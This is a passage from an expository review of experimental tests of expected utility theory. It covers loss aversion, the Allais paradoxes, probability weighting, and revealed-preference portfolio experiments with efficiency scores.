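Curvature of the utility function could not explain the refusals either. For gains up to about €150, the students' answers implied an almost straight utility curve. Their answers on losses suggested that a loss counted about twice as much as an equal gain (2.36 times based on average answers, 1.75 times based on medians).

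The most direct test described the same final outcomes in two ways. In the first, students would receive an extra €11 if the experimenters drew this question for payment, and they chose whether to take a bet that would win €11 or lose €10. In the second, the extra payment was €1, and they chose between €10 for sure and a gamble on €21 or nothing. In both cases, the safe choice left a student with €11 and the gamble left €22 or €1. The chance of winning was each student's own corrected chance, close to one half on average. When the description included a loss, 78% of the students chose the safe option, compared with 62% when it did not.

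No theory based only on final wealth can explain that difference. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that reference dependence, through loss aversion, causes Rabin's paradox and that probability weighting contributes nothing. The evidence for the first claim is good, though the gap amounts to about 12 students out of 77 (p = 0.04). The second claim is harder to accept in full. Adjusting the odds for rank-dependent weighting reduced refusals from 88% to 74%, and 62% still chose the safe €10 when the choice involved no loss. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute that remaining caution to the low weight people give to an even chance of a gain, but they treat it as separate from the paradox because Rabin's bet involves a loss.

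## What choices between lotteries show

If people rank lotteries by expected utility, the choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953 are a problem for utility curves of every shape, not only for the concave curves over wealth that Rabin's argument challenges.

### Allais's choices

Andreoni and Sprenger (2009), in *Certain and Uncertain Utility*, reproduce Allais's original problems, which had prizes in French francs. In one of them, a person makes two choices:

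| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 million for certain | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the gamble on 500 million in the second. The only change between the two choices is that an 89% chance of 100 million in both options has been replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, this should not affect which option people prefer. Economists call the usual pair of answers the common-consequence effect. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, gave these answers himself before deciding that he had made a mistake. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with prizes of 2,400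 and 2,500. In the first choice 82% took the certain 2,400, and in the second 83% took the gamble on 2,500.

Allais's other problem keeps the prizes and scales down the chances. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, people first choose between $3,000 for certain (A) and an 80% chance of $4,000 (B). They then choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 (C) and a 20% chance of $4,000 (D), so that both chances are a quarter of what they were. In the first choice 80% took A, and in the second 65% took D. This is the common-ratio effect. (The sums were hypothetical, and the original currency was Israeli pounds.)

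No utility curve gives both A and D. The zero point of utility is arbitrary, so let the utility of nothing be 0. Then

choosing A means u(3,000) > 0.8 · u(4,000);

choosing D means 0.2 · u(4,000) > 0.25 · u(3,000), or, multiplying by four, 0.8 · u(4,000) > u(3,000).

The two lines contradict each other. The same steps lead to a contradiction for the choices in francs, where the first choice implies that 0.11 · u(100 million) exceeds 0.10 · u(500 million) and the second implies the reverse.

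The proof uses only the utilities of two prizes, so it holds whether the curve between them is smooth or has corners or steps. Allais's choices are inconsistent with the constant rate at which expected utility changes with the probabilities, so any theory that accounts for those choices has to specify where the rate changes.

### Curved probability weights

Prospect theory puts the change mainly at the ends of the probability scale. With the curves Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, $3,000 has 78% of the value of $4,000. An 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.61, so a certain $3,000 is preferred to an 80% chance of $4,000. A 20% chance gets a weight of 0.26 and a 25% chance gets 0.29. The smaller chance therefore has 90% of the weight of the larger one, and a 20% chance of $4,000 is preferred to a 25% chance of $3,000. The weighting function produces this reversal without a jump or corner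 between 0 and 1.

In 2020 Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger published a test of whether these weights depend on an outcome's rank, as the 1992 theory assumes. Suppose a lottery offers a 40% chance of $30, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. The experimenter raises the $24 by a few dollars and finds the reduction in the $18 that leaves the person indifferent between the new lottery and the original. The size of that reduction shows how much weight the person gives the $24 relative to the $18. The experimenter then repeats this with $23 in place of the $30, which makes the $24 the best prize. With the 1992 weights, the weight on the $24 rises from 0.16 to 0.32 while the weight on the $18 stays the same, so the person should accept almost twice as large a reduction.

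Bernheim and Sprenger found changes about a tenth as large as the usual versions of prospect theory predict. Further measurements showed that people weight probabilities non-linearly, so nearly linear weights could not explain the result. But if weights are non-linear and don't depend on rank, people should sometimes prefer plainly worse lotteries, as in the example of the two separate 10% chances. Bernheim and Sprenger did not find the predicted preference for worse lotteries. They suggested that people also dislike lotteries with many different outcomes.

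Peter Wakker replied in 2023 that the experiment had measured rules of thumb instead of preferences. The $30 or $23 prize is the same before and after the adjustment, so a participant can ignore it and trade the other two amounts against each other. Wakker pointed to earlier experiments that had avoided this problem and found that rank matters, and he called the proposed alternative theoretically unsound. His objection could explain why the answers hardly changed. But on his account, participants who ignored a prize they could see in both options were not using rank-dependent weights in those choices.

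### A jump at certainty

Allais thought that people depart from expected utility close to certainty, and that far from certainty they behave much as it predicts. Andreoni and Sprenger model this idea with two utility curves, v for a certain outcome and u for the outcomes of a gamble. If v lies above u, a sum loses value as soon as there is any doubt about getting it. Each curve can be smooth in money, but the value of a sum drops abruptly when its probability falls below 100%, which violates the continuity axiom.

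In a test of the idea, 134 students at the University of California, San Diego, each made one hypothetical choice. Of the 52 who chose between 10 million for certain and a 99% chance of 50 million, 42% took the 10 million. Another 40 chose between a 99% chance of 10 million and a 98% chance of 50 million, and 22.5% of them chose the 10 million. For the remaining 42, the chances were 98% and 97%, and 31% chose the 10 million. The drop from 42% to 22.5% when the 10 million was no longer certain was statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the rise from 22.5% to 31% was not.

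This is weak evidence for a jump. If one student in the first group had answered differently, p would have been about 0.07. A steep but continuous weighting function also predicts that most of the change comes at the first step. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, a student takes the safer option in the first choice if 10 million is worth at least 91% as much to them as 50 million. This threshold rises to 95.5% in the second choice and 96.5% in the third. Distinguishing this prediction from a jump would take far more than 134 students.

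A jump also makes people prefer plainly worse options. Someone for whom a certain 10 million is worth more than 50 million in a gamble would also choose the certain 10 million over a coin flip between 49 million and 50 million. Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu reported something close to this in 2006. They divided 60 students in Chicago into three groups. One group offered more on average for a $50 gift certificate than another did for a lottery with equal chances of a $50 or a $100 certificate. Uri Simonsohn reproduced the result, but Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen traced it to participants who had misunderstood the lottery.

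### Reference points and targets

A corner in the utility curve at a fixed reference point can't explain Allais's choices, because the two-line proof covers curves with corners. The reference point has to change with the lottery. In a theory that Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin published in 2007, people compare what they get with what the chosen lottery led them to expect, and disappointment hurts more than a pleasant surprise pleases. The value of a chance p of winning H is then

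p · u(H) − Λ · p(1 − p) · u(H),

where Λ measures how much worse the disappointment is. The second term is zero at certainty and largest at even odds. Suppose that utility is a straight line and Λ is 0.5. The certain $3,000 is worth 3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 2,880, so the person takes A. C is worth 469 and D is worth 480, so the person takes D. The corner at the expected outcome has turned into a smooth curve in the probabilities.

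Kahneman and Tversky had already shown in 1979 that a change of reference point can reverse choices. They asked 70 people to imagine they had received 1,000 and then to choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000, and 84% took the 500. They asked 68 others to imagine they had received 2,000 and then to choose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% took the gamble. In both cases, the safe option leaves a person with 1,500 and the gamble leaves 1,000 or 2,000. The reversal shows that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point. It doesn't show that the utility curve has a corner there, since a smooth curve that bends down for gains and up for losses would produce the same choices. The experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, which described the same bet with and without a loss, comes closer to testing for a corner.

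In 2008, Enrico Diecidue and Jeroen van de Ven proposed a different irregularity, which arises when a person has a target, such as breaking even. In their model, the value of a lottery is its expected utility, plus a bonus multiplied by the chance of reaching the target, minus a penalty multiplied by the chance of missing it. This is the same as expected utility with a curve that jumps at the target, like the curve of the woman who needs $10,000 for an operation, so the model cannot produce the common-ratio or common-consequence effect either.

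A target can explain a concern with the overall chance of winning. John Payne reported evidence of this concern in 2005. In his experiments, people could improve one outcome of a gamble with several gains and losses. They often chose an improvement that raised the overall chance of coming out ahead, even when prospect theory predicted a different choice. However, when Diecidue and van de Ven tested their model with Moshe Levy in 2015, they found little sign of a jump in utility at zero. Elif Incekara-Hafalir and two colleagues reported in 2021 that people strongly dislike any chance of getting nothing, and suggested that this dislike could partly explain the apparent taste for certainty in Allais's choices.

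### Preference or noise?

All these theories assume that the usual answers reflect what people prefer. But people often give different answers to the same question, and random errors can produce the common-ratio effect even among people whose preferences follow expected utility. Cutting the chances to a quarter cuts the difference in expected utility between the options to a quarter. If errors stay the same size, they will reverse the second choice more often. If errors follow a bell curve, a person who prefers A and C and picks A 80% of the time would pick C only 58% of the time.

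In that example a majority still picks C, but in Kahneman and Tversky's data a majority picked D. A mixed group can produce that result too. Suppose two-thirds of a group prefer A and C, and the rest prefer B and D. If the first group always picks A but picks C only half the time, and the others make no errors, then two-thirds of all answers are A in the first choice and two-thirds are D in the second. Even Kahneman and Tversky's figures of 80% and 65% could be explained this way, but the explanation would be contrived. People who prefer the safer options would have to hardly ever err in the first choice and choose almost at random in the second, and the others would have to do the opposite.

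Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and three colleagues proposed a way around this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). They asked participants for two valuations instead of two choices. A participant might state the prize that would make an 80% chance of winning it as good as a guaranteed sum, and then the prize that would make a 20% chance of winning it as good as a 25% chance of the same sum. Under expected utility, the two answers are the same, apart from errors that should cancel out over many people. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic common-ratio preference, though the same people showed the common-ratio effect when they made choices.

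Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, dispute this conclusion. If errors affect utility, the amount of money people state depends on utility along a curve, so equal errors up and down in utility do not cancel out in money. Scaling down the chances turns the same error in utility into a larger error in money, which can shift the two average valuations by different amounts. They prove that, under one set of assumptions used to show that paired choices are biased, people who follow expected utility could give almost any pair of average valuations.

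They recommend counting an experiment as showing the effect only if more than half of the answers are A and fewer than half are C. They applied this rule to the 143 experiments that Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023) collected in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*. It detected the effect in 41% of them and the reverse effect in 7%. In the experiments from the 2024 paper, it detected each in 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference partly to the choice of prizes and probabilities. In one calculation, a person who followed prospect theory without error showed the common-ratio effect in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, because in most of the others one option was clearly better in both choices.

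Their rule works well for one person who chooses repeatedly. But when each member of a crowd chooses once, the rule would count the group in which two-thirds choose A and two-thirds choose D as showing the effect, even though everyone in it follows expected utility.

To avoid this problem, researchers have to ask each person the same question many times. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times. The students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases. The researchers also recorded how long each answer took, because people tend to answer more slowly when two options are nearly equal. They inferred that a student preferred one option only if, for any given length of time, the student had chosen that option within that time at least as often as the other. When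 this condition holds, no pattern of errors, symmetric or lopsided, in a very wide class of models can reverse the conclusion.

The method identified a preference in about 89% of cases. In one pair of choices, students chose between 16 Swiss francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21, and then between a 25% chance of 16 and a 20% chance of 21. Across the three common-ratio problems, between 9% and 14% of students preferred the riskier option when the other was certain, and between 52% and 65% preferred it when both chances were lower. The common-consequence effect was smaller. The share preferring the riskier option rose from 37% to 52% in one problem and from 34% to 53% in another, but did not rise in the third.

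This is the best evidence that the effects are not only errors, though it concerns choices between two lotteries. How people express a preference also matters. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found that responses differed systematically depending on whether people chose between options, priced them or rated how happy the options would make them. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* reports that much of the common-ratio effect may be an artefact of choosing between two options at a time, but that other departures from expected utility remain when people rank all the options together.

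### Away from the famous numbers

Most of the evidence comes from a few combinations of probabilities. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 143 common-ratio experiments and 81 common-consequence experiments. A third of the common-ratio experiments used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, and 42% of the common-consequence experiments used Allais's. The table shows the percentage of participants who gave the usual pair of answers minus the percentage who gave the opposite pair.

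| Effect | At the famous probabilities | At other probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | 30 | 19 |
| Common consequence | 17 | −3 |

These figures come from paired choices, so errors may have inflated or reduced them. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with 2,102 online participants and 20 combinations of probabilities. Each participant gave valuations for four of the combinations and then made choices using the same probabilities. One in five received a bonus that depended on one of their answers.

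In one combination, the average participant considered $15 for certain as good as a 50% chance of $38. When the choice was between a 20% chance of $15 and a 10% chance of a larger prize, the larger prize had to be only $33, a drop known as the common-ratio effect. When the choice was between $15 for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of $15, a 10% chance of a larger prize and a 10% chance of nothing, the larger prize had to be only $29. Under expected utility, all three figures would be the same. Under the common-consequence effect, the third would be above $33, but it was lower.

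Across all 20 combinations, the common-ratio effect was strongest when the chances shrank to a tenth, and it disappeared when they shrank only to a half or to 80%. The common-consequence effect appeared, in a mild form, when the riskier option initially had an 80% or 90% chance of winning. It turned into a strong opposite effect when that chance was 30%. The participants' choices showed the same patterns as their valuations, with more noise. (McGranaghan and colleagues had picked the prizes so that errors in different choices would roughly offset each other.)

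Many people show the common-ratio effect, at least when the chances fall sharply. The common-consequence effect is weaker and depends on the probabilities being close to those Allais used. Contrary to many theories, neither effect is a general feature of preferences. Prospect theory with its usual weighting function predicts both effects at every combination of probabilities, but in the new data the two effects often go in opposite directions.

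People also seem to like mixtures. If someone finds a certain $15 exactly as good as a 50% chance of $38, then under expected utility, an 80% chance of getting the $15 and a 20% chance of getting the gamble should be equally good. The average valuations imply that people like this mixture more. To explain this, McGranaghan and colleagues propose adding to expected utility a term equal to the total chance of winning something multiplied by the average value of the possible winnings. The mixture offers a better chance of winning than the gamble alone and a larger possible prize than the certain $15. They developed this formula after seeing the data, so it still needs testing on new choices.

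Averages hide large differences between people. The most frequent combination in the data was a common-ratio effect, a reversed common-consequence effect and a liking for mixtures, but it accounted for only 15% of cases. The two classic effects, common-ratio and common-consequence, appeared together in 21%. Much of this variation is noise. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that differences in preference account for about 30% of the variation in the two effects.

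### Changing only the worst prize

Allais's problems change the probabilities, but some people also reverse their choice when the probabilities stay the same. Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, describe someone who chooses between two lotteries, each with a 90% chance of $0. The first adds a 10% chance of $150, and the second adds a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $200. The person chooses the second lottery, which is riskier, but switches to the first when $90 replaces the $0 in both.

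Expected utility rules out this switch because the 90% chance adds the same utility to both lotteries, whatever its prize. Rank-dependent weighting also rules it out, since $90 is still the worst prize and the weights stay the same. So does prospect theory if the reference point remains at $0.

Honda and Sun tested the idea with 150 people online and 67 students in a laboratory. Participants saw a table of ten choices between two lotteries. Only the worst prize changed from row to row, rising from nothing to about $4 in the online version. Participants marked the row, if any, where they would switch from one lottery to the other. Of the 217 participants, 120 (55%) switched, but only 57 of them moved to the safer lottery as the worst prize rose, as in the example, while 63 moved to the riskier one. The two lotteries had the same average payoff in every row, so participants who hardly cared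 which they received could have marked a row at random, which would also produce a nearly even split.

A later stage provides better evidence. Honda and Sun used each participant's earlier answers to estimate which prizes the person found disappointing and how much risk of disappointment the person would tolerate. They then tailored common-ratio problems to that person. When the change in probabilities crossed the estimated tolerance, 35% of participants reversed their choice, compared with 4% when it did not. For common-consequence problems, the figures were 19% and 8%. Random answers alone would not produce such gaps. However, other theories that allow for Allais's effects might also predict more reversals when the chance of a poor prize changes a lot.

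In Honda and Sun's model, a person averages utilities by probability, as in expected utility, but the utility curve depends on the lottery. In a simple version, the person uses one curve when the chance of a disappointing prize is low and a lower curve when it is high. In the example, $0 is disappointing and $90 is not, so replacing the $0 with $90 changes which curve the person uses. Honda and Sun choose values that give the riskier lottery a higher average utility on the lower curve (3 versus 2.5) and the safer lottery a higher average on the other (18.5 versus 17.5).

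Each curve can be smooth, and people whose choices stay on one side of the threshold behave exactly as expected utility predicts. But the value of a lottery can jump when a prize crosses the line between disappointing and acceptable, or when the chance of disappointment passes the tolerated level. A weakness of the model is that, with enough curves, it can fit many patterns of behaviour. Researchers can test it only by checking whether people obey independence among lotteries with the same chance of disappointment.

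### How strong is loss aversion?

Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 2.25 for loss aversion came from only 25 students. Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai and two colleagues have since combined 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017 in economics, psychology and other fields. They put the average at 1.96, with a 95% probability that it lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Lukasz Walasek and two colleagues fitted prospect theory consistently to a smaller set of experiments on risky choices and got a much lower figure, about 1.3.

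The range of gains and losses in an experiment can affect how much loss aversion it finds. In 2015 Walasek and Neil Stewart showed some participants even chances of winning up to $40 or losing up to $20, a common design in this field, and found the usual loss aversion. When gains and losses covered the same range, loss aversion disappeared. When the losses ranged up to $40 and the gains only up to $20, people gave gains more weight than losses. Participants seem to have judged each amount partly by comparing it with the others they had seen. A loss-aversion estimate of 2 may depend partly on which gambles the experimenter chose.

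Estimates of loss aversion also depend on who takes part. Jonathan Chapman, Erik Snowberg and two colleagues measured it in three surveys representative of the United States population, with about 3,000 participants in total and real money at stake. They reported in 2022 that about half of the population is loss tolerant, meaning that they weigh gains more heavily than equal losses. Many people accepted gambles that would lose money on average. Experts had predicted that 70% to 90% of participants would be loss averse. People with higher cognitive ability were more likely to be loss averse, which may help explain why experiments with university students found it so often.

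A loss-tolerant person's utility curve is steeper for gains than for losses, so it bends at the reference point in the opposite direction from a loss-averse person's. Such a person would accept a small bet even at slightly unfavourable odds. An analyst who assumes that everyone weighs losses twice as much as gains would therefore get the direction of the bend wrong for about half of the people in those surveys.

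## What portfolio experiments show

Estimates of loss aversion usually assume a particular formula, so a poor fit may be due to the formula rather than the theory. Portfolio experiments avoid this problem by collecting enough choices from each person to test whether any utility function could fit them.

### Dividing a budget

In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007), Choi, Fisman and colleagues recruited 93 students and staff at Berkeley. Each participant saw a straight line on a screen showing all the ways to divide a budget between two accounts. One line might offer 80 tokens in the first account, 60 in the second, or any mixture in between, such as 40 and 30. After the participant picked a point, the computer chose one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. In some sessions the two accounts were equally likely, and in others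 one was twice as likely as the other. Each person made 50 choices on randomly drawn lines, and the experimenters paid out one choice at 50 cents a token.

Economists call such accounts securities. Each pays in one state of the world and nothing in the others, and the slope of the line gives their relative price. Holding equal amounts removes all risk but usually lowers the average payoff. A single choice reveals a lot about the person's preferences, because they chose that portfolio over every other one on or below the line. When lines cross, as they often do over 50 rounds, choices can contradict one another.

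### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency score

Suppose a participant has $60 to spend on blue and red tokens in each of two rounds, and a coin flip decides which colour pays.

| Round | Price of blue | Price of red | Choice | Cost of the other round's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 12 blue, 24 red | $36 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 28 blue, 4 red | $48 |

In round 1, the participant could have bought the round 2 portfolio and spent the remaining $24 on more tokens, so the round 1 portfolio must be strictly better. The same reasoning applied to round 2 implies that the round 2 portfolio must be strictly better. No utility function that rises with the number of tokens can satisfy both conditions.

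Choices can also contradict each other in longer cycles, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that choices without such cycles always fit some utility function. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives the modern version of his result. A finite set of choices from budgets fits some increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle in which each choice cost at least as much as the next one would have, and at least one cost strictly more. This condition is called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If it holds, a continuous and concave utility function also fits, so such data can't refute continuity or concavity without also refuting every increasing utility function.

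The proof builds the function from the choices. For each choice xₜ, made at prices pₜ, one finds a number uₜ and a positive multiplier λₜ, and sets

U(x) = the smallest, over all t, of uₜ + λₜ · (cost of x at prices pₜ − cost of xₜ at prices pₜ).

Each choice defines a plane, and the utility of a portfolio is the height of the lowest plane at that point. The resulting utility function has corners where these lowest planes meet.

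Hardly anyone makes 50 choices without a contradiction, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency score, the largest share of every budget that one can keep while removing all contradictions. In the example, cutting the budgets to 80% leaves $48, and the round 2 choice is no longer evidence that the person prefers its portfolio to the one from round 1. That breaks the cycle, so the score is 0.8. One can read this as the person wasting up to 20% of the budget.

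To see what counts as a high score, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who picked points on the lines at random. The simulated people scored 0.60 on average, and none scored above 0.95. Researchers often use 0.95 as a threshold, following a suggestion by the economist Hal Varian, though it is arbitrary. Most of the real participants scored much higher than the simulated ones. The number of rounds matters because, with only 10 choices each, 20% of random choosers would have been perfectly consistent.

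### Testing expected utility without a formula

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Allais*, used the same kind of score to test all the axioms of expected utility together. They asked 168 students in California to divide 50 budgets among three securities, each with a one-in-three chance of paying. They then calculated three scores for each student, measuring how closely the student's choices fit each of the following: any increasing utility function, an increasing utility function that also respects first-order stochastic dominance, and expected utility.

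When the securities are equally likely to pay, buying more of the more expensive one than of the cheaper one violates dominance. The participant in the two-round example did this in both rounds. Swapping the colours would have given the same lottery for $48 in round 1 and $36 in round 2. The choices are consistent with dominance only if the budgets shrink to 60%, so the dominance score is 0.6.

To test expected utility, the researchers used a method from *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017). They listed zero and the payoffs that appeared in a person's choices, then looked for utility numbers that rise with the payoff and make each choice at least as good as every affordable combination of the listed payoffs. If such numbers exist, a continuous utility curve fits all the person's choices. The test does not restrict how the curve bends.

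In the example, the listed payoffs are 0, 4, 12, 24 and 28. A portfolio of 28 blue and 12 red tokens would have cost $52 in round 1. Choosing 12 and 24 instead requires u(12) + u(24) to be at least u(28) + u(12), so 24 tokens would have to be at least as good as 28. This is impossible if the utility curve is increasing. But if the budgets shrink to 60%, a smooth power curve with an exponent of about 0.64 fits both choices. The expected-utility score is therefore also 0.6, and dropping the independence axiom would not improve the fit.

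Most of the students resembled this participant, with smaller losses. The table shows the share of them scoring above 0.95.

| Requirement | Students above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Any increasing utility function | 63.1% |
| A utility function that respects dominance | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 16.1% |

Independence matters only in the step where the pass rate fell from 28.0% to 16.1%. By then 72% of the students had already failed, about six times as many as failed at that step. The average score was 0.875 for dominance and 0.852 for expected utility, so the average student lost 12.5% of the budget before independence was imposed and another 2.3% because of it. The first loss was larger for 143 of the 168 students.

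Rank-dependent utility and the 1992 version of prospect theory respect dominance, so their scores cannot exceed the dominance score. On average they could recover at most 2.3% of the budget. Theories that give up transitivity, such as regret theory, do no better. Dembo and colleagues found that every student with a contradictory cycle also had two choices that directly contradicted each other, and those theories do not allow such direct contradictions.

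The small effect of independence might mean only that the test was too easy. To check this, the researchers simulated people who always respected dominance but otherwise chose at random. Just over 20% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with three securities, compared with more than 80% with two, so the three-security test is reasonably demanding. The high scores with two securities weaken an earlier finding by Polisson and colleagues that around half of the consistent participants in two-security experiments also fitted expected utility.

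### What the score misses

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, argue that shrinking budgets is a poor way to measure distance from expected utility. The theory restricts the rate at which a person trades one payoff for another, and changing the size of a budget does not change that rate. They instead measure how much prices, beliefs or marginal utilities would have to change for the choices to fit the theory. In three experiments with more than 1,000 participants each, they found that many people had efficiency scores close to 1 but were far from expected utility. Those scores measured how closely choices fit any utility function at all, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the results for the 168 students.

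A calculation supports their objection, though. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility buys equal amounts of two equally likely securities when one costs 10% more. This is the wrong choice, but it loses only about 0.1% of the budget. Even when one security costs 50% more, the loss is only 2%. People's responses to prices could therefore depart noticeably from expected utility while losing them no more than the 2.3% in the students' average scores.

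The experiment also kept every probability at one third, so it provides no evidence about chances of 1% or 99%, or about how people choose when all chances shrink together, as in Allais's problems. A low score does not show that a student has no utility curve, since careless clicks would lower the consistency and dominance scores whatever the student's preferences.

### How a kink shows up

Someone with a smooth utility curve and no other risk takes any favourable bet if the stake is small enough. So when two securities are equally likely to pay out, such a person holds equal amounts of them only if their prices are equal. If one is even slightly more expensive, trading a little of it for a larger amount of the other is a favourable bet.

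Choi and colleagues compared this with a model by Faruk Gul, in which the worse payoff counts α times as much as the better one. The value of a portfolio (x₁, x₂) is the smaller of

α · u(x₁) + u(x₂) and u(x₁) + α · u(x₂).

If α is 1, this is expected utility. If α is 1.5, the tokens lost by moving away from equal holdings count 1.5 times as much as those gained, so the person keeps equal amounts unless one security costs more than 1.5 times as much as the other. On a graph of holdings against relative prices, the kink appears as a flat stretch. As with rank-dependent preferences, this can happen even if the curve u is smooth.

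The researchers fitted this model, with a power curve for u, to 80 of their 93 participants. They left out nine whose choices were too inconsistent and four who followed unusual patterns. The estimate of α was above 1 for 56 of the 80. In the sessions with equal odds, the median estimate was 1.18. This implies first-order risk aversion, with a premium of about 8% of the stake for a small even gamble.

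The figure of 56 somewhat overstates the evidence. The model did not allow α below 1, so errors could only raise the estimate for a person without a kink. Choi and colleagues describe just over half of the participants as having a significant aversion to losses or disappointment, and the rest as close to expected utility.

Estimates for individual participants can be wrong in both directions. One participant spent almost the same sum on each security whatever the prices, as logarithmic utility implies, but a few stray choices led to an estimate of 1.64, which wrongly indicated a kink. Another bought only the cheaper security when the prices were far apart and equal amounts when they were close. This person's estimate was only 1.04, which left most of the equal holdings unexplained, because no continuous response to prices could reproduce the sudden switch. According to Choi and colleagues,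 their method was more likely to miss a visible kink than to indicate one that was not there.

Polisson and colleagues later tested the kinked model on these and other data without assuming a formula for u. They found no evidence that it explained the choices of many people whose choices expected utility couldn't explain, although rank-dependent utility seemed to explain some. But they used efficiency scores, which are based on lost money, and a kink of this size barely affects them. Someone with logarithmic utility and an α of 1.18 would score above 0.996 for expected utility, so the test can't rule out the kinks that Choi and colleagues estimated.

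### When the probabilities are unknown

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that people avoid bets whose probabilities they don't know, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested for it using data that David Ahn and three colleagues had published in 2014, in which 154 people each made 50 portfolio choices involving three securities. One security had a known one-in-three chance of paying. The other two had a combined two-thirds chance, split between them in an unknown proportion. A person could avoid the ambiguity by holding equal amounts of those two.

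Theorists have modelled this behaviour with and without a corner. In the kinked model, a portfolio's value is

⅔ · α · u(smaller) + ⅓ · u(known) + ⅔ · (1 − α) · u(larger),

where "smaller" and "larger" are the two payoffs with unknown chances. When α is ½ this is expected utility. With an α of 0.6, the smaller payoff counts 1.5 times as much as the larger, and the person holds equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities until one costs more than 1.5 times the other.

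In the smooth model, the person works out the portfolio's expected utility for every way of splitting the two-thirds. The person then transforms these expected utilities with another curve, φ, and averages the results, weighting each split by how plausible it seems. If φ is concave, bad splits count for more and the person dislikes ambiguity. There is no corner, so equal holdings are best only at equal prices.

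The researchers could test the kinked model in the same way as expected utility. Once they fixed α, each choice gave a set of linear inequalities in the unknown utilities, and a computer could check the inequalities for one value of α after another. The smooth model depends on u, φ and the plausibility weights, all of them unobserved. Even with φ and the weights fixed, the inequalities are not linear, because φ applies to whole expected utilities. A workable test would have had to assume formulas for φ and the weights, so its results would not have been comparable with the others.

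They therefore compared the kinked model with probabilistic sophistication. Under probabilistic sophistication, a person acts as if each security had a definite chance of paying, here one third, and respects dominance, but need not obey independence. The kinked model fitted 66 people better (42.9%), probabilistic sophistication fitted 69 better (44.8%), and the two tied for 19. The table gives the share of people scoring above each level.

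| Model | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Kinked model | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Upper limit for models of ambiguity | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

The test behind the upper limit requires only that a person treat the two ambiguous securities alike and respect dominance given the known probabilities, conditions that both the kinked and the smooth model meet. For 80 of the 154 people, this limit was farther from the expected utility score than from a perfect score. Theories beyond expected utility thus have much more to explain here than when the probabilities are known.

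The 42.9% is not evidence for kinks over smooth curves, because probabilistic sophistication also allows kinks, and someone with smooth ambiguity aversion might well fit the kinked model better than a model without ambiguity aversion. At the 0.90 level, the gap between 39.6% and 68.2% leaves ample room for a smooth model to do better. The best value of α was also close to ½ for most people, which implies only a short flat stretch. A few people showed a much stronger pattern. One held almost equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities in nearly every round, and scored 0.660 for expected utility, 0.852 for the kinked model and 0.928 for the upper limit.

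### Smooth and kinked functions can fit the same choices

Afriat's construction always gives a utility function with corners, but the corners are a by-product of the proof. Dziewulski and colleagues report a result by Pierre-André Chiappori and Jean-Charles Rochet, and by Marcel Richter and Rosa Matzkin, that an infinitely differentiable utility function fits all of a person's choices if two conditions hold. The choices must contain no cycles, even among portfolios of equal cost, and the person must never pick the same portfolio at two different sets of prices. Someone who holds equal amounts of each colour can still meet the second condition, because 30 tokens of each in one round and 33 of each in the next are different portfolios.

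If preferences respect dominance and two securities are equally likely to pay, their labels should not matter. Under a smooth utility function, a small additional amount of either security must then add the same utility when holdings are equal, so choosing exactly equal holdings at unequal prices would contradict smoothness. But choices on the screen moved in steps of 0.2 tokens, and Choi and colleagues treated portfolios within one token of each other as the same when they tested consistency. At that resolution, a utility function with a corner cannot be distinguished from a smooth one that bends sharply within a fraction of a token. The test of expected utility has a similar limit because it finds utility numbers for a finite list of payoffs and does not determine the slope of the curve at any of them.

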